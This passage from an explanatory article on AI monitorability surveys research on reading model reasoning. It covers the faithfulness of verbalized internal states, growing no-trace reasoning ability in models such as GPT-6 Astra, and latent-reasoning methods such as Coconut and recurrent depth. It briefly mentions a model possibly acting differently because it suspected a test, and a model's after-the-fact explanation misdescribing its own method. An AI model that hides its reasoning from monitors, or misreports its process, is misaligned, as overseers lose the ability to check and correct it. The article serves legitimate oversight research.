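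Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make descriptions more reliable. They tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's states revealed an author's native language, a book's historical period, the method behind a mathematics answer, or whether a misleading hint had caused a mistake. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the scores for mathematical methods and historical periods fell while reconstruction kept improving. The hint score stayed flat, whatever changes they made to the design.

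### The description needs its own test

Šekrst and Geld compare this to the problem of unfaithful written traces. Training rewards a written trace for leading to the right answer and a verbal readout for containing enough to rebuild the internal state. Neither reward requires an accurate account of the model's process, yet readers take both texts as reports of it. Researchers therefore have to test whether a readout is faithful, as they do with a written trace.

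Checking that a description is accurate isn't enough, because it covers only one layer at one token, and the model may not use what that state contains. To claim that a model declined to commit blackmail because it suspected a test, a researcher needs evidence that the state represents suspicion and not just an artificial-looking prompt, and that reducing the suspicion changes what the model does. A description that omits suspicion isn't evidence that suspicion was absent, just as a trace that omits a hint doesn't show that the model ignored it.

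Training verbalizers to be truthful helps only with some claims. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy during the last 50 rounds of training, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions made fewer errors mainly by becoming vague. For example, one described a notice about a Korean language event as an "academic event or presentation announcement". The judge in the final version ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the reward improved accuracy mainly on points that a reader could already check against the text.

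Denamganaï proposes training and testing these systems on whether they can tell a true account from an equally specific false one. Researchers can easily write such pairs for facts about a conversation, but to write them for a model's reasoning, they would first have to know which account was true.

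## Models that reason more without writing

The necessity argument for reading traces applies only to problems that are too long for a model to solve between one written token and the next. If models can do more reasoning between tokens, they need to write for fewer problems, and more of their reasoning exists only in internal states. To find out how much reasoning a model can do without writing, researchers ask it to answer immediately and look for the hardest problems it still solves.

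### How hard a problem can a model solve silently?

In AISI's checks of models before release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the model took or how many steps it carried out. AISI published the checks in December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), and the results appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

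Another project turns human times into a score called a time horizon. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, report that the horizon for answers without a written trace has doubled roughly every year. A model's 50% time horizon is the typical time that people need for tasks the model gets right half the time. To find it, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates. A common form of the curve is:

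success(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *H* at 40 minutes and *β* at 1, a model would solve 80% of 10-minute problems and 20% of 160-minute ones. A model with a 40-minute horizon can therefore still fail many much shorter problems.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from the same project, puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the tasks were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the project's 37 benchmarks, so there were few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The estimate is consistent with an earlier AISI figure of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Before Astra, the project's median prediction was that horizons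 could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. At one doubling a year, a rise from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years.

The time a person takes to solve a problem is an imperfect guide to how much serial computation it needs. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, while a model may recognise the right one immediately. But Astra also did much better than earlier models on tasks that require a chain of steps, such as following a series of links through a table. This suggests that the improvement includes longer silent reasoning as well as better recall.

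In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of what gives models this ability. One factor was the perplexity of the base model, meaning the model after it has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the tokens in a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token) )

Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, reasoned better without a written trace. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Since developers train base models to predict text well, the ability to reason without writing would probably keep growing even if nobody changed the network's design. OpenAI found that some architectural changes increase it too.

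OpenAI calls the ability to reason without writing an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still produce an informative written trace.

### What the model feeds back in place of a word

In a standard model, the software chooses each token from the final state *h*, and only that token's vector enters the first layer on the next pass.

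Coconut skips the choice of a token. A special marker starts the silent phase, during which the final-layer state at each position becomes the input at the next one. Another marker ends the phase, and the model writes its answer. CODI, a 2025 method, does the same but first passes the state through a small trained network:

| Method | Next input |
|---|---|
| Written trace | The vector of the token chosen from *h* |
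| Coconut | *h* |
| CODI | MLP(*h*) |

In a 12-layer model, six of these latent steps let a result pass through all the layers seven times before the model writes anything. This gives the model serial depth that filler dots can't provide.

Coconut and CODI both still use written reasoning during training. Coconut starts with complete traces and replaces one written step at a time with a latent step, until no written steps are left. CODI trains a single network to solve problems both with written steps and with latent ones, and makes the network's internal states at a key token near the answer similar in the two versions.

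Recurrent depth adds computation within a single pass by sending the model's state through the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. Suppose a network has 4 opening layers, a block of 8 that it runs five times, and 4 closing layers. Its state goes through 48 layers, but it stores the weights of only 16. Unlike Coconut, such a model can write a normal trace, although it may do more computation between one word and the next.

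### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), *The Information* reported in September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. "Neuralese" is machine reasoning in a form that people can't reliably read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it to his statement.

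According to a later online commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes Astra's reduced monitorability to its general capabilities and not to architectural changes, "including their use of recurrent depth". The quoted words are the commentator's paraphrase. If the paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI has acknowledged using recurrent depth, but this evidence is second-hand, unlike the limit on depth, which OpenAI has claimed publicly.

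Pachocki's figure is somewhat reassuring, because a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 still has to write out its reasoning on long enough problems. But the figure doesn't show whether any added depth comes from loops or ordinary layers, or how Astra's depth compares with that of the models just before it. It therefore can't explain the jump from 6 minutes to 40. Better use of each layer could account for much of the jump, which would fit the finding about perplexity.

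### Does the model need its latent steps?

Before researchers interpret a latent step, they need to know whether the model's answer depends on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent steps each. They then stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five steps and checked whether the answer matched the one after all six.

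On two sets of logic problems, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the latent models rarely needed any latent steps to reach their answer, while models with written traces needed 47% to 98% of their steps. On grade-school arithmetic, the latent models needed some of their steps. Aswal and colleagues saw the same contrast when they removed Coconut's steps.

Yet on ProsQA the latent models were more accurate than models that answered directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspected that this advantage came from training, because the direct models had never seen worked solutions. They therefore trained single models that could each answer directly, with a written trace, or with latent steps. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy latent steps added over direct answers, first between separately trained models and then within one model.

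| Method and base model | ProsQA, separate models | ProsQA, one model | Arithmetic, separate models | Arithmetic, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 small | 22.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 | −0.3 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 9.8 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| CODI, GPT-2 small | 5.6 | 0.2 | 25.4 | 5.9 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 11.2 | −0.4 | 25.9 | −2.4 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that training explains the advantage on logic problems. Their figures suggest much the same for arithmetic, where only one of the four models clearly benefited from its latent steps. This makes the result of stopping early harder to interpret. A model that always had six latent steps at the end of its training may do badly with two because it never learned to answer well after two, even if a differently trained model could answer well with none. The differences also don't show whether training in all three modes improved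 the direct answers or weakened the latent ones.

### Reading the latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe limited the rest of their study to arithmetic. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The standard solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the unembedding step to Coconut's latent states, 30 ranked first at one position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last.

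To do this at scale, they took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent step and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known solution, requiring each operand to appear before its result. For Coconut on GPT-2 small, they found the standard solution in 54% of the problems the model got right. The figure rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when operands could also come straight from the question. For the other three models, the figure was 65% to 71% when operands could come from the question and 8% to 17% when they could not, because these models' latent states mostly contained intermediate results.

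As a control, they searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five random solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time. This shows that the top ten tokens don't contain just any numbers, but the control is weak because a solution to another problem usually involves different numbers. Incorrect solutions built from Carmen's own numbers would be a stricter test. The latent states rarely contained signs such as + or ×, so the search recovers a sequence of numbers and the researcher supplies the operations.

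Their second method doesn't need a known solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at a latent step, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each one by editing the question. If 30 comes from 10 × 3, changing Carmen's crossword time from 10 to 12 minutes should change 30 to 36. For Coconut on GPT-2 small, this method produced a complete set of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

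The edits make this better evidence than a single reading because they show that the state changes with the quantity it seems to represent. They still don't show that the answer depends on that state, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe both sets of results as correlational. The method also worked worst on wrong answers, where it would be most useful for monitoring. It found complete steps for them up to 62 percentage points less often than for correct answers. Given that gap, missing steps could at least warn that an answer is unreliable.

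Moving from GPT-2 small to the larger Llama model reduced the share of verified solutions by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut, but by no more than 8 for CODI. Two base models are too few to establish a trend. A more basic limitation is that all these models learned from written solutions, which may be why their latent states resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. A developer could pretrain a recurrent-depth model this way, with nothing pushing the state after each loop towards a readable word.

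### How latent steps lose their influence during training

A study from July 2026 followed latent reasoning through training and did not rely on finished models alone. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, used ProsQA, in which a model reads statements that link categories and decides which of two candidates a chain of links leads to. They edited one link so that the chain to the original answer broke and a chain to the other candidate appeared. A search program confirmed each change, which gave them 405 pairs of problems. They then measured how often a model that had solved the original also followed the edit:

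responsiveness = P(correct on the edited problem | correct on the original)

During one stretch of Coconut's training on GPT-2 small, accuracy on the originals rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The number of correct originals rose from about 295 to about 367, but the number of pairs with both versions correct fell from about 205 to 104, so the model was learning to give the right answer without following the chain. At the checkpoint with the best validation results, Coconut's responsiveness was 0.17, compared with 0.73 for a model with written traces, 0.04 for CODI and almost zero for a model that answered directly.

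Editing a problem could in itself have lowered the model's accuracy, so Jin and colleagues also made edits that left the answer unchanged. Late in training, Coconut answered 96.8% of these problems correctly, compared with 20.9% of those where the edit changed the answer. It could therefore handle edited problems, although a model that ignored the edits would produce the same pattern.

They next replaced all the latent states with zeros, with averages, or with random vectors of the same length. On ProsQA, this changed fewer of GPT-2 small's answers as training went on. In the larger Llama model, responsiveness and sensitivity to random vectors fell together, with a correlation of 0.89 over ten checkpoints, but any two quantities that decline during training will tend to correlate. In the finished CODI version of Llama, random vectors changed 1.4% of answers and zeros changed 36.9%, so a researcher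 who tried only random vectors could have concluded that the latent states were idle, and one who tried only zeros could have concluded that they were important.

The influence of the latent states also depended on the answer format. Jin and colleagues trained separate Coconut models on two versions of the same arithmetic problems, one with two answers to choose from and one where the model had to produce the number. Over time, replacing the latent states changed fewer answers on the two-choice version and more on the other. Coconut beat written traces only on the two-choice version, where its latent states were losing influence. A latent reasoning model's good score is therefore weak evidence that the latent reasoning produced it.

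Tracking the model during training also helped Jin and colleagues find the cause. Responsiveness fell when the training schedule replaced written steps with latent ones, and when they delayed the replacement by six rounds of training, responsiveness fell six rounds later. They then trained each latent state to predict the first token of the concept that the missing step would have reached. Final responsiveness rose from 0.10 to 0.30 with no loss of accuracy, though it remained well below that of written traces. The experiment covers only one task and one small model, but it suggests that developers could train latent steps to be both more readable and more useful.

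### More need for internal measurement, fewer ways to check it

As models get better at reasoning without writing, the dispute can seem settled in favour of internal states. If a model can solve a 40-minute problem before it writes anything, its trace may contain nothing about the solution, leaving probes, patches and verbal descriptions as the only ways to study its reasoning. Coconut is the clearest case because its silent phase produces no text for a monitor to read.

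Researchers often use text to check their internal readings. Boppana and colleagues could call some reasoning performative only because they had a trace to compare with the probe's readings. Anthropic's researchers judged their descriptions of internal states partly by whether the claims in them matched the conversation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for written solutions in the latent states of models that had learned from such solutions. If models stop producing text, or learn to reason without it, these comparisons become harder.

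Researchers could ask the model to solve the same problem again in writing, but the new trace would come from a different run and might describe a different method. An explanation given after the fact may also misdescribe the method the model used, as Claude's did when it claimed to have carried the 1.

Some checks don't need a written trace. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, like Jin and colleagues, edited the question in a way that should have had a known effect, then looked for that effect in the latent states or in the answer. Interventions and planted signals also work on a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. But these edits were possible because arithmetic and chains of links have steps that a program can work out in advance. Researchers have no such list of correct steps for an agent that decides how to carry out a long assignment without writing its reasoning down, so they would have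 to validate their tools on simple problems and trust them on harder ones.
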